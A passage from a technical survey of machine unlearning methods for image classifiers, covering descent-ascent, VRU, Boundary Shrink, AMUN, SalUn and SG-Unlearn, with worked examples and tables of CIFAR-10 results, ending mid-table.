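Mavrothalassitis and colleagues blame these failures on the statistical dependence between forgotten and retained data. The forgotten frogs resemble the retained ones, so raising the loss on some affects the others. They work this out for a form of logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. It rests on these assumptions:

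- The loss on an example is exp(−*y*⟨*w*, *x*⟩), which is easier to solve than the usual logistic loss, and there is a penalty of (λ/2)‖*w*‖² on the size of the weights.
- The examples fall into groups that use separate features, so that each weight can be worked out on its own.
- Every example that is active on a feature (has a nonzero value there) satisfies *y*·*x* = 1 on it, which means that it always pushes the weight up.

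If a share *s* of the training examples is active on a feature, the best weight for that feature satisfies λ*w* = *s*·e^(−*w*), so *w* = W(*s*/λ), where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(*z*)·e^(W(*z*)) = *z*. When descent-ascent weights the two average losses equally, *s* is the share of retain-set examples active on the feature minus the share of forget-set examples active on it.

Suppose 270 of 900 retained examples and 20 of 100 forgotten examples are active on the feature, with λ = 1. The original model is trained on all 1,000 examples, of which 290 are active, so its weight is W(0.29) ≈ 0.230. Retraining on the retain set gives W(0.3) ≈ 0.237. Descent-ascent gives W(0.3 − 0.2) = W(0.1) ≈ 0.091.

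The weight should rise slightly, from 0.230 to 0.237, because the forgotten examples are active less often than the retained ones and removing them raises the active share. Ascent lowers it instead, because it reverses the upward push from every active forgotten example. Stopping early doesn't help, since the weight moves away from the correct value throughout its fall from 0.230 to 0.091. The final error is more than twenty times what it would be without unlearning.

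The direction of the error depends on the proportions. In the next table, the retain set and λ are fixed, and only the number of active examples among the 100 forgotten ones changes.

| Active forgotten examples | Original weight | Retrained weight | Descent-ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 0.230 | 0.237 | 0.091 |
| 30 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.000 |
| 40 | 0.243 | 0.237 | −0.112 |

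With 2 active examples, descent-ascent improves on the original model. With 40, it first moves the weight toward the retrained value, but passes it almost at once and continues to −0.112, so it would work only if stopped at the right time. The row with 30 is most like random forgetting, because the forgotten examples are active exactly as often as the retained ones. Retraining therefore changes nothing, but descent-ascent removes the weight entirely. For these numbers, the theorem covers forget sets with between 3 and 30 active examples.

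The result also depends on keeping λ the same when the dataset shrinks, as ordinary training would. If λ rose in proportion, from 1 to 1.11, the retrained weight in the main example would be W(0.27) ≈ 0.217, which is below the original 0.230. Descent-ascent would then start in the right direction but still go much too far. The example proves that descent-ascent can be worse than doing nothing, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

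Training on the retain set afterwards can fail to repair the damage when the loss has more than one minimum, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show in another small example. They place 14 points in four clusters and try to unlearn two of the four points in one cluster. Under descent-ascent, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points at the same position, so the model behaves as if the cluster were empty. Its best decision boundary then classifies 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, compared with 11 after retraining. This worse boundary lies at a local minimum that ordinary fine-tuning may never leave.

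The paper names the very small size of these models as its main limitation. Dependence between the two sets is a plausible explanation for the failures on CIFAR-10, but those experiments also varied the size and influence of the forget sets, so they do not isolate the effect of dependence.

### When forget gradients help

A single ascent step of the right size can come very close to retraining if the examples have almost nothing in common. Melamed and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers and for networks with two layers. After long training, the weights of a linear classifier are approximately a weighted sum of its training examples:

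*w* ≈ Σᵢ λᵢ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢ.

Here the λᵢ are the examples' coefficients, not the penalty. The loss gradient on a forgotten example points along that example's own term, so a step of the right length removes that term and leaves the others alone. If the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, the predictions on the retained ones hardly change, and the resulting classifier points in almost the same direction as the retrained one. But in an experiment with a two-layer network, ten examples and 1,000 dimensions, a step much longer or shorter than the prescribed one gave a clearly worse result.

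The theorem is consistent with the failures on CIFAR-10 because it assumes almost no dependence between examples. For a linear classifier with 50,000 training examples of length about 1, it requires every inner product between two examples to be below 0.0000005. Random vectors typically meet this requirement only in trillions of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and two photographs of frogs are much more alike than two random vectors.

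Variance-reduced unlearning (VRU), the method of Van Waerebeke and colleagues, does not need unrelated examples. It draws a random retained example *r* and a random forgotten example *f* at each step and moves against

*g* = ∇ℓ(θ; *r*) − ∇ℓ(θ₀; *r*) − (|*F*|/|*R*|) ∇ℓ(θ₀; *f*).

The last two terms sum to zero on average, because the gradients of the two sets cancel at the original model. So *g* is on average the retain gradient, and the steps lead to the retrained model and stop there. The extra terms reduce the randomness because, as long as θ is near θ₀, the first two gradients are almost equal for any given *r*, and their difference varies little between examples. The forget gradient is evaluated only at θ₀, so it can't grow as the loss rises.

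In the example with 20 active forgotten examples, VRU ends at the right weight. If each example's loss includes the penalty, the average gradient at the original weight is about −0.0079 on the retain set and 0.0715 on the forget set. Multiplying 0.0715 by the factor |*F*|/|*R*|, which is 1/9, gives 0.0079, so the two terms cancel and the steps lead to 0.237.

VRU finishes by adding enough random noise to the weights to guarantee (ε, δ)-unlearning. The proof covers strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so have only one minimum. In the known bounds, halving the permitted error doubles the number of steps for VRU but quadruples it for the best earlier method of this kind. Van Waerebeke and colleagues also prove that, when the forget set and the permitted error are both small enough, VRU needs fewer steps in the worst case than any gradient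 method that ignores the forget set and gives the same guarantee.

VRU was tested on logistic regression for handwritten digits, with forget sets of 0.1% to 10% of the data and computation equal to ten passes of retraining. It had the lowest excess loss on the retain set among the certified methods and the retraining baselines, with an advantage of almost a factor of 100 when the forget set was 0.1% of the data. In a separate comparison with SCRUB, NegGrad+ and plain fine-tuning, VRU had the highest excess loss when the forget set was 10% of the data, because the noise grows with the forget set. These results depend on the loss having a single minimum, which isn't the case for a deep network, and on starting almost exactly at the original optimum.

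Xie and colleagues use the same cancellation when only a small sample of the retained data is available. They aim to correct the bias caused by bad data, not to protect privacy. For squared loss, they prove that their method's worst-case error is within a constant factor of the best possible for any method with the same information. For common losses, the estimate does not need the retained sample's labels, because they cancel when one gradient is subtracted from the other.

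For descent-ascent itself, there is now a formula for its distance from retraining. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, compare the models' outputs instead of their losses or weights. They study linear regression, where the method minimises the retained loss minus ρ times the forget loss, each summed and divided by the number *n* of all training examples. On any set of inputs *A*, its predictions differ from the retrained model's by

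(ρ/*n*) *K*_AF (*I* − (ρ/*n*) *K*_FF)⁻¹ *e*.

Here *e* is the list of the retrained model's errors on the forgotten examples. The matrix *K*_FF, called self-leverage, measures how strongly forgotten examples can shift predictions on the forget set, given the retained data. *K*_AF measures the same for predictions on *A*.

With only one forgotten example, *K*_FF/*n* is a single number *k*, and the difference on that example is *e*·ρ*k*/(1 − ρ*k*). If *k* = 0.5, the error on the forgotten example is a third larger than the retrained model's when ρ = 0.5, twice as large when ρ = 1, and ten times as large when ρ = 1.8. When ρ is 2 or more, there is no unique minimum.

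Descent-ascent therefore ends close to the retrained model if ρ is small, if the retrained model already predicts the forgotten examples well, or if those examples have little leverage. With ρ = 0 the difference disappears, because the method then trains only on the retain set until it converges. In this analysis, the ascent term only adds error to the final model. It might still speed up the optimisation, but the formula doesn't show how long that takes.

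For neural networks, the formula is an approximation. Zhao and colleagues tested it on MNIST and on a classifier that used fixed image features from CIFAR-10. For descent-ascent and two related methods, the correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.89 to 0.98 on forgotten examples and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained ones. The predicted sizes of these differences were less accurate, with relative errors between 0.25 and 0.84. The predictions were useless for pure gradient ascent, which has nothing to keep the model near the retrained one.

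These tests favoured the formula in two ways. The reference model was trained on the retain set from the original weights rather than from scratch, and the optimisation for this check started from that reference model. Zhao and colleagues report that starting from the original model, as real unlearning does, can lead to a different solution, for which the formula fails.

Their class-forgetting experiments on MNIST show why the loss can be a misleading target. Four methods all reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and almost the same forget loss, between 4.37 and 4.40, but the distance between each method's outputs and the reference model's on that class varied by a factor of about 58.

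### Unlearning from the forget set alone

VRU and descent-ascent both use retained data, while plain gradient ascent uses only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that for some learning algorithms, no method limited to those two inputs can always succeed.

One of their examples is a learner that returns the smallest positive example as its threshold. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3, 5 and 95, and another has them at 3, 90 and 95. Both produce the threshold 3. After 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first and 90 for the second. An unlearning procedure that receives only "threshold 3, forget 3" has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, or the same distribution of answers, which cannot be close to both 5 and 90.

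The same problem affects the hard-margin support-vector machine, a standard linear classifier that depends only on the examples closest to its boundary. Even when each request removes just one example, no finite value of the privacy parameter ε can hold for all datasets and requests with this classifier, unless the procedure can ruin models that need no unlearning.

A model can avoid this limit by storing more about its training data. For datasets of *n* examples from *N* possible values, an ordinary threshold learner retains about log(*N*/*n*) bits about the data. Radić and colleagues show that supporting any request to delete up to *m* examples requires storing on the order of *m*·log(*N*/*n*) bits. With a million possible values and 1,000 examples, the ordinary learner keeps about 10 bits, while supporting up to 100 deletions requires roughly 1,000.

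These are worst-case results about particular learners. A large neural network memorises a lot about its training data, and the theorem does not show that the information needed for a given deletion is missing from it. Gradient ascent might still fail to use that information, and one reason is the divergence that Yu and colleagues proved for linear models trained in different orders. Each ascent step multiplies the difference between two such models along the directions of the forget set. If the difference grew by 10% per step, it would be more than 100 times as large after 50 steps. Nothing corrects this growth, because the update has no term that compares the model with the retained data.

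## How can adversarial examples be used to forget?

Random relabelling avoids the unlimited loss of gradient ascent, but its labels are arbitrary. If a picture of a frog gets the label "ship", the new label conflicts with thousands of other frogs and ships in the training data. A better-chosen wrong label should cause less conflict. An adversarial attack can find one quickly by searching for a small change to the image that makes the model predict a different label.

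Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, used this idea to make a model forget an entire class. They first looked at how a model retrained without that class classifies images of it. The retrained model assigned most of the images to a few specific classes, and they lay near the edges of those classes, where predictions are uncertain. Random labels don't reproduce this pattern.

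### A nearby wrong label

Their method Boundary Shrink works as follows:

1. For a forgotten image *x* with label *y*, compute how the loss changes with each pixel value.
2. Change every pixel value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: *x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ₀; *x*, *y*)).
3. Run the original model on *x*′ and note the label it gives.
4. Discard *x*′ and fine-tune the model on the unaltered image *x* with the new label.

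The change to the image can be visible, so ε can be fairly large and a single step is usually enough, but a large step may pass the nearest class and land in another one. Boundary Expanding, a faster variant, skips the search for the nearest class. It adds an extra output to the network, trains the network to activate that output on the forgotten images, and then deletes the output. Both methods use only the forget set.

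Chen and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with All-CNN, a small image network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Forgotten class (training images) | Other classes (test images) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 85.74 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.22 | 86.50 |
| Random labels | 10.40 | 81.81 |
| Boundary Shrink | 5.94 | 83.13 |
| Boundary Expanding | 8.96 | 81.07 |

Boundary Shrink was 4.8 times as fast as retraining, and Boundary Expanding was 29.7 times as fast. The nearby labels did better than random labels on both measures, but ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set came closest to retraining in accuracy. Chen and colleagues reject fine-tuning because it took much longer than their methods and because a membership inference attack still identified most of the forgotten images.

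The method in *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) also relabels images with the nearest wrong class. In one experiment, the forget set was photographs of eyes with an opening at least 12 mm high. The paper reports that forgotten images the model had classified as thyroid eye disease moved to the nearest other class, and that a few points near the old boundary were also misclassified.

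Even a well-chosen wrong label may not make a model behave like a retrained one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny built a membership attack that uses the probability the model assigns to the class most similar to the forgotten one, and found that existing class-forgetting methods were vulnerable to it.

Training on wrong labels is even less suitable for forgetting a random set of images, since retrained models still classify most of the forgotten images correctly. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used Boundary Shrink to forget a random half of CIFAR-10, accuracy on test images fell to 50.16%, compared with 91.85% after retraining.

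### AMUN keeps the altered image

AMUN, short for adversarial machine unlearning, puts the wrong label on the altered image and leaves the original image with its correct label. The algorithm has five steps:

1. For a forgotten image *x* with label *y*, start with a small search radius *r*.
2. Search for an image within distance *r* of *x* that the model misclassifies. The attack, projected gradient descent, takes 50 steps that raise the loss, each of length 0.1*r*, and moves the image back whenever it leaves the radius.
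3. If the model still answers *y*, double *r* and search again.
4. Once the answer changes, store the altered image *x*′ with the model's wrong answer *y*′.
5. When every forgotten image has such a copy, fine-tune the original model on the copies, the correctly labelled forget set and the retain set. Without access to the retain set, use only the copies and the forget set.

Because the radius doubles, the final radius is at most about twice the smallest one that would have worked for the attack, unless the starting radius was already too large. For very large forget sets, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues got somewhat better results by leaving the original forget-set examples out of the fine-tuning.

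The search takes a fair amount of computation. With 5,000 forgotten images, each radius requires up to 250,000 gradient computations, equivalent to five passes over CIFAR-10, compared with the 200 passes used for retraining. With 25,000 forgotten images, each radius requires up to 1.25 million gradient computations, while retraining on the other 25,000 images takes 5 million. If a typical image needed three radii, the search would use up to three quarters as much computation as retraining.

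### Why confidence falls and accuracy mostly doesn't

The wrong label on *x*′ is the one the model already gives it, so training on *x*′ mostly strengthens a prediction the model already makes. If the model calls the altered frog a cat with a probability of 0.55, the loss on that copy is only 0.6. If the original frog were labeled "cat" and the model gave that label a probability of 0.001, the loss would be 6.9, and the model would have to change a lot to reduce it.

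The original frog is very close to the copy, though, and it still has the label "frog". A simplified case with two classes shows how the pair affect each other. Let *a* be the log-odds of the correct label on the original image, so that the model's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)). Suppose that the log-odds can fall by at most *c* between the original and the copy, because the two are close and the model's output changes smoothly. The combined loss is

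ln(1 + e^(−*a*)) + ln(1 + e^(*a* − *c*)),

which is smallest at *a* = *c*/2. If *c* is 12, the model can fit both labels almost perfectly and its confidence in the original is 99.8%. If *c* is 6, the confidence is 95.3%, and if *c* is 2, it is 73.1%. A closer copy means a smaller *c* and lower confidence, but the confidence stays above 50%, so the original keeps its correct label. This is roughly what unlearning should do to an ordinary image in random forgetting.

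In a real network, *c* isn't fixed, because further training can make the output change more sharply between the two images. Other training images also influence the prediction. The drop in confidence therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of fine-tuning. The method has no built-in way to stop when the confidence reaches the retrained model's level.

### Results with retained data

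Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and drew three random forget sets of each size. They ran every method three times on each pair of model and forget set, for a total of 27 runs per method and size. They tuned the settings on a separate random forget set, which is fairer than picking the best of the final runs. However, the 27 runs are not independent, because they all start from the same three trained models.

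The next table lists the published average gaps to retraining, with the RMIA attack for the membership part.

| | With retained data, 10% | With retained data, 50% | Forget set only, 10% | Forget set only, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 1.74 | 1.38 | 4.31 | 4.29 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.28 | 4.62 | 68.53 | 5.13 |
| Boundary Shrink | 3.48 | 32.01 | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| SalUn | 1.44 | 1.36 | 4.11 | 4.40 |
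| AMUN | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 2.51 |
| AMUN with SalUn's mask | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

When methods could use the retained data, AMUN came closest to retraining for both sizes of forget set. After forgetting 10% of the images, the model still classified 95.45% of those images correctly, about one point more than the retrained models did. Its test accuracy was 93.45%, about one point lower than theirs. The attack's AUC was 50.18%, practically the same as guessing.

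AMUN's figure of 0.33 for 50% forgetting is probably too low, because its four mean differences from retraining in the same results (1.41, 0.29, 0.54 and 0.02 points) average 0.57. Averaging run by run would give at least 0.57, so it can't explain the lower figure. The same calculation gives 1.42 for SalUn, so AMUN is still clearly ahead, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4.

AMUN also led when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced RMIA with an older confidence-based attack. Its gap was 0.59 for 10% forgetting and 1.37 for 50%, compared with 1.56 and 3.06 for SalUn. AMUN may not lead in other set-ups, since it did less well in tests by Mirlach and colleagues.

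### What SalUn's mask contributes

SalUn was the strongest of the older methods in this comparison. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, start from random relabelling but update only the weights for which the gradient of the forget loss, computed at the original model, exceeds a threshold in size. The idea is that these "salient" weights matter most for the forget set, so changing only them should do less damage elsewhere. Fan and colleagues report a gap of 0.2 percentage points to retraining for random forgetting on CIFAR-10, much smaller than the 1.44 that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured.

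In the table, the mask makes little difference to random relabelling when retained data are available. It lowers the gap from 1.74 to 1.44 for the smaller forget set and from 1.38 to 1.36 for the larger one. The mask helps AMUN only when no retained data are available. In that case, freezing weights may prevent some of the damage that training on the retain set would repair.

It may not matter much which weights the mask selects. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping everything else the same. It tested class-wise forgetting in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by checking whether the forgotten class was still recognisable from the network's internal features. The three versions gave statistically equivalent results.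 On CIFAR-10, all three had recovery of the forgotten class about 52 percentage points higher than the retrained model.

Habbati and colleagues found that about 92% of the squared forget gradient on CIFAR-10 was in the network's last layers before they applied any mask. All the masks therefore left the update concentrated in those layers. SalUn's masks for different forgotten classes also overlapped heavily, so they weren't very class-specific. These experiments don't cover random forgetting, but they are a good reason to include a random mask in any test of SalUn or of AMUN with a mask.

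### Forgetting without retained data

A company may no longer have the retain set, or privacy rules may restrict its use. In the table's columns for this case, gradient ascent on 10% of the data destroyed the model, while random relabelling, Boundary Shrink and SalUn left it almost unchanged. After each of these three methods, the model still correctly classified 100% of the images it was meant to forget, and the attack's AUC was between 61% and 63%, close to its 64.17% for images that a retrained model did train on.

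Tuning is probably the reason. Without retained data to repair the damage, wrong labels on real images quickly ruin a model, so the setting with the smallest gap is one that hardly changes the model. A gap of about 4 here means that the method had almost no effect. The 50% figures for these methods are also too low. SalUn's mean differences average 5.77, not the published 4.40.

When AMUN was used to forget 10% of the training images, accuracy on those images fell to 94.28%, almost the same as the 94.49% after retraining, and the attack's AUC fell to 52.24%. Test accuracy also fell, to 91.67%, compared with 94.33% after retraining. For 50% forgetting, test accuracy was 89.43%, and accuracy on retained images was 4.34 points lower than after retraining. Most of AMUN's remaining gap from retraining is therefore lost accuracy on images it was not meant to forget.

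There are other ways to forget a class without retained data, because the model's own output contains a reasonable target. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes DELETE (Zhou et al., 2025), which removes the forgotten class from the model's output and rescales the other probabilities to add up to one. If the model gives an image of an automobile 98% for "automobile", 1.5% for "truck" and 0.5% for the rest, the new target is 75% for "truck" and 25% for the rest. This is plausible for a model that has never trained on automobiles, but it would be wrong for random forgetting, where the model should still classify the image as an automobile.

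Adversarial examples can also protect the knowledge a model is meant to keep. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* describes *Learn to Unlearn*, a 2024 method by Cha and colleagues that trains the model to misclassify the forget set, while using adversarial examples and a penalty on weight changes to preserve everything else. AMUN's results are consistent with this use, since its mislabelled copies do surprisingly little damage even when they make up most of the training data.

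### Swapping the images or the labels

To find out whether AMUN needs real adversarial examples, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the copies with four other sets of the same size:

- the original images with the adversarial labels *y*′, as in Boundary Shrink
- the original images with some other wrong label
- the adversarial images with a wrong label other than *y*′
- random images at the same distance from the originals, with the labels *y*′.

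They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on each set for 20 passes and tracked its test accuracy. Adding the real adversarial examples to the full training data left accuracy about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy fell slightly when they used only the forget set and the adversarial examples. It fell further when they used the adversarial examples alone, but the model remained fairly accurate even though all of those labels were wrong. The four substitutes lowered accuracy much more, especially without retained data.

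So the image and label have to match. A random image at the same distance usually isn't one that the model would call a cat, so the label "cat" conflicts with what the model has learned. The experiment measured only the damage, so it doesn't show whether the substitutes would also have lowered the model's confidence on the forget set. Mixing forgotten images with retained ones also produces nearby training images, but it requires retained data.

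### Cheaper adversarial examples

Two changes would make the search less expensive. One is a weaker attack that computes the gradient once and moves in that direction until the prediction changes, with a small random change to the image if that fails. The other is to reuse adversarial examples made for a different model with the same architecture. These are the average gaps, again as published:

| | With retained data, 10% | With retained data, 50% | Forget set only, 10% | Forget set only, 50% |
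|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual AMUN | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 2.51 |
| Weaker attack | 0.92 | 1.81 | 3.46 | 3.29 |
| Examples from other models | 1.57 | 1.15 | 3.07 | 6.70 |
| SalUn | 1.44 | 1.36 | 4.11 | 4.40 |

Using a weaker attack or borrowed examples made AMUN worse in every case. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues write that AMUN with the weaker attack still outperforms earlier methods, but its gap was larger than SalUn's with retained data and 50% forgetting. They make the same claim for borrowed examples without retained data, but at 50% forgetting that gap was 6.70, also larger than SalUn's.

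The weaker attack found a more distant copy for more than 96% of the images. In the two-class calculation, greater distance means a larger *c*, which lets the model fit both labels without losing much confidence. This agrees with the measured results for 10% forgetting without retained data, where the membership attack's AUC was 56.58% with the weaker attack and 52.24% with the usual one.

Adversarial examples borrowed from another model fail for a different reason. The new model may classify the altered frog correctly, which makes the stored label wrong, as in random relabelling. When 50% of the data was forgotten without using retained data, borrowed examples reduced test accuracy to 83.61%, about six points below AMUN with its own examples.

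### Models that resist adversarial attacks

AMUN worked well without retained data even on models that are hard to fool. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 models whose layers they had limited so that a small change in the input could cause only a small change in the output. More than 97% of the adversarial examples were farther from the original images on these models than on ordinary ones. When AMUN forgot 10% of the training data, the attack's AUC was 49.55%, compared with 49.95% for retraining, and test accuracy was 87.55%, compared with 89.01%.

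The copies are farther away, but the output also changes less over a given distance, so the two effects partly cancel and *c* need not grow. These models are also an easy case for unlearning because they reveal less about their training data. On the retrained versions, the attack distinguished retained from forgotten images with an AUC of only 54.08%, where random guessing would give 50%.

The results were worse for models with adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. After 10% forgetting without retained data, the AUC was 54.61%, so the attack could still identify some forgotten images. With retained data, it was 47.18%, slightly too low. The published results don't include the models' resistance to adversarial attacks after unlearning. This matters because AMUN trains a model to give wrong answers on the same kind of input that adversarial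 training teaches it to classify correctly. AMUN's membership tests also use the forgotten images unchanged, so they could miss forgotten knowledge that reappears after small changes to the input.

### Several deletion requests in a row

In practice, deletion requests come in over time. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore removed 10% of CIFAR-10 in five batches of 1,000 images, each time starting from the model produced by the previous request. They kept the settings they had tuned for removing 10% at once. After each batch, they measured how well RMIA separated retained from forgotten images and subtracted how well it separated forgotten from test images. A high score means that the forgotten images look more like new data than like training data.

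AMUN scored higher than all the older methods throughout. It did slightly better when it made new adversarial examples for the updated model before each request than when it prepared them all on the original model. Each round of unlearning moves the decision boundaries a little, so the prepared examples become less accurate.

Unlearning became less effective with each request, whether or not retained data were available. With retained data, the images in the fifth batch were in the retain set for the first four requests, so the model trained on them four more times and became more confident about them before it had to forget them. Without retained data, accuracy on retained and test images fell with each request because each update used only 1,000 images and their copies.

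Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest collecting unlearning requests and handling them together, or including a sample of the retain set. Waiting is a reasonable way to protect the model, but it leaves the data of those who asked first in the model for longer. A service with a steady stream of requests would also receive more than five, and the decline over just five suggests that it would occasionally need a full retraining.

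### A bound on the distance to the retrained weights

AMUN comes with a theorem about the distance between the unlearned weights θᵤ and the retrained weights θᵣ. It covers a single forgotten image *x* with label *y* and a copy *x*′ with label *y*′ at distance δ, under these assumptions:

- The total loss on the training data and the copy is convex in the weights. It is also β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes at most β times as much as the weights do.
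- The loss changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between inputs. The theorem states this for the model, but the proof applies it to the loss.
- The original and retrained models both have almost zero loss on their own training data.
- Unlearning consists of one gradient step with a learning rate of 1/β.

The result is

‖θᵤ − θᵣ‖² ≤ ‖θ₀ − θᵣ‖² + (2/β)(*L*δ − *C*),

where

*C* = ℓ(θ₀; *x*′, *y*) + ℓ(θᵤ; *x*′, *y*′) − ℓ(θᵣ; *x*, *y*) − ℓ(θᵣ; *x*′, *y*′).

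Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use the bound to explain why AMUN should work better when the adversarial copies are closer to the originals and also fool the retrained model, when the model is smoother, and when fine-tuning doesn't fit the copies too closely. The results with the weaker attack support using closer copies.

The theorem's assumptions are very different from the conditions in the experiments. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which isn't true of a deep network, and that unlearning takes one step for one image, whereas AMUN fine-tunes for ten passes on thousands of images. The slides for *Not All Wrong is Bad* (2025), the conference version of the work, call the assumptions of certified unlearning impractical, but the theorem relies on assumptions that AMUN's developers describe as common in that field.

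AMUN seems to work because the gradient from the original image opposes the gradient from its copy, as in the two-class calculation. Assuming near-zero training loss removes this effect. If the loss on the original is zero, its gradient is also zero, and the single step depends only on the copy.

It's also unclear how often the bound shows any improvement. The term ‖θ₀ − θᵣ‖² is the squared distance before unlearning, so the bound guarantees progress only if *C* is greater than *L*δ. The original model has almost no loss on *x*, so its loss on *x*′ with the correct label can be at most about *L*δ. The first term of *C* can therefore cancel *L*δ but not exceed it, and progress requires at least

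ℓ(θᵤ; *x*′, *y*′) > ℓ(θᵣ; *x*, *y*) + ℓ(θᵣ; *x*′, *y*′).

Suppose the unlearned model gives the copy's wrong label a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51, and the retrained model gives the original's correct label 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. If the retrained model gives the copy's wrong label 0.5, its two losses add up to 0.74, and the bound doesn't show an improvement. If it gives that label 0.8, they add up to 0.27, and the bound shows an improvement provided *L*δ exceeds the original model's loss on the copy with the correct label by less than 0.24.

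The retrained model must therefore be more confident than the unlearned model in the copy's wrong label, even though only the unlearned model trained on that copy. This can happen if an adversarial example transfers unusually well, but the results with borrowed examples suggest that many don't. When the condition fails, the bound still holds, but it allows the unlearned weights to be farther from the retrained ones than the original weights were.

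## What does training against a membership auditor achieve?

AMUN lowers a model's confidence on the forgotten images, but it has no way to stop at the confidence a retrained model would have. A membership inference attack could show when to stop, because for a random forget set it should do no better than chance on a retrained model. *Discriminative Adversarial Unlearning* (Sharma, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) and *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2025) fit such an attack, the auditor, during unlearning. They adjust the model until the auditor can't distinguish the forgotten examples from unseen ones, and then count those examples as forgotten.

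### The game in SG-Unlearn

Di and colleagues call their method SG-Unlearn, after the Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. The unlearner moves first by choosing the model's weights θᵤ. The auditor then responds as follows:

1. Run the model on the forget set and on equally many test examples, and record an output for each, such as the loss or the list of class probabilities.
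2. Label the outputs 1 for forgotten examples and 0 for test examples.
3. Split the labelled outputs into a training part and a validation part.
4. Fit a classifier φ that separates the two labels in the training part as well as possible.
5. Measure its success, *M*, on the validation part.

The unlearner looks for the weights that minimise

*L*(θᵤ; *R*) + α · *M*(θᵤ, φ(θᵤ)),

where α sets how much the auditor's success counts against the loss on the retain set. The classifier is written φ(θᵤ) because the auditor fits a new one whenever the model changes.

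This makes the problem harder than fooling a fixed classifier. Suppose the auditor flags every image with a loss below 0.4. Raising the loss on forgotten images to 0.41 would keep them from being flagged, but refitting the auditor would move its threshold. SG-Unlearn therefore has to compute how the auditor will change in response to the model's outputs.

### Differentiating through the auditor

Let *T* and *V* be the outputs in the training and validation parts. By the chain rule, the gradient of the auditor's success is

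d*M*/dθᵤ = (∂*M*/∂*V*)(∂*V*/∂θᵤ) + (∂*M*/∂φ)(∂φ/∂*T*)(∂*T*/∂θᵤ).

The first term is the effect of new validation outputs on a fixed auditor, and the second is the effect of refitting the auditor. (Di and colleagues print a formula with only the second term.) The difficult factor is ∂φ/∂*T*, because φ is the result of an optimisation and has no explicit formula.

Implicit differentiation avoids the need for one. At the auditor's optimum, φ satisfies a set of equations, *f*(*T*, φ) = 0. If *T* changes slightly, φ must change so that the equations still hold, which gives

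∂φ/∂*T* = −(∂*f*/∂φ)⁻¹ (∂*f*/∂*T*).

The auditor in most of the experiments is a linear support-vector machine. In its simplest form, it finds the shortest weight vector *w*, and an offset *b*, such that

*z*ᵢ(*w*·*s*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every output *s*ᵢ,

with *z*ᵢ = 1 for forgotten examples and −1 for test examples. At the optimum, *w* = Σ λᵢ*z*ᵢ*s*ᵢ and Σ λᵢ*z*ᵢ = 0, where λᵢ is zero unless the output lies exactly on the margin. Only the outputs on the margin affect the boundary.

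Suppose the outputs are losses, and the highest loss on a forgotten image is 0.2 and the lowest on a test image is 0.6. The margin equations are 0.2*w* + *b* = 1 and 0.6*w* + *b* = −1, so *w* = −5, *b* = 2 and the threshold is 0.4. Differentiating both equations with respect to the forgotten image's loss gives 0.2*w*′ + *b*′ = 5 and 0.6*w*′ + *b*′ = 0, so *w*′ = −12.5 and *b*′ = 7.5. We can therefore calculate, without refitting the auditor, that raising that loss from 0.20 to 0.21 would move the threshold from 0.400 to about 0.405. Real outputs overlap, especially once unlearning starts to work, so practical support-vector machines allow some points on the wrong side, with a penalty.

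Each round of SG-Unlearn takes a gradient step on the retain loss, solves the auditor's problem, and then takes a step that reduces the auditor's success. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. The time needed to solve the auditor's problem can grow with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the forget set could make this step take eight times as long. A specialised solver for linear support-vector machines is faster.

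### How close SG-Unlearn comes to retraining

Di and colleagues tested random forgetting with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and with BERT, a language model, on a collection of newsgroup posts. They chose each method's settings by maximising validation accuracy minus the attack's accuracy, a criterion that doesn't require a retrained model. The table shows their results for forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The average gaps are calculated from the published means.

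| | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.96 | 92.30 | 92.91 | 50.83 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 98.86 | 98.51 | 91.14 | 54.57 | 3.21 |
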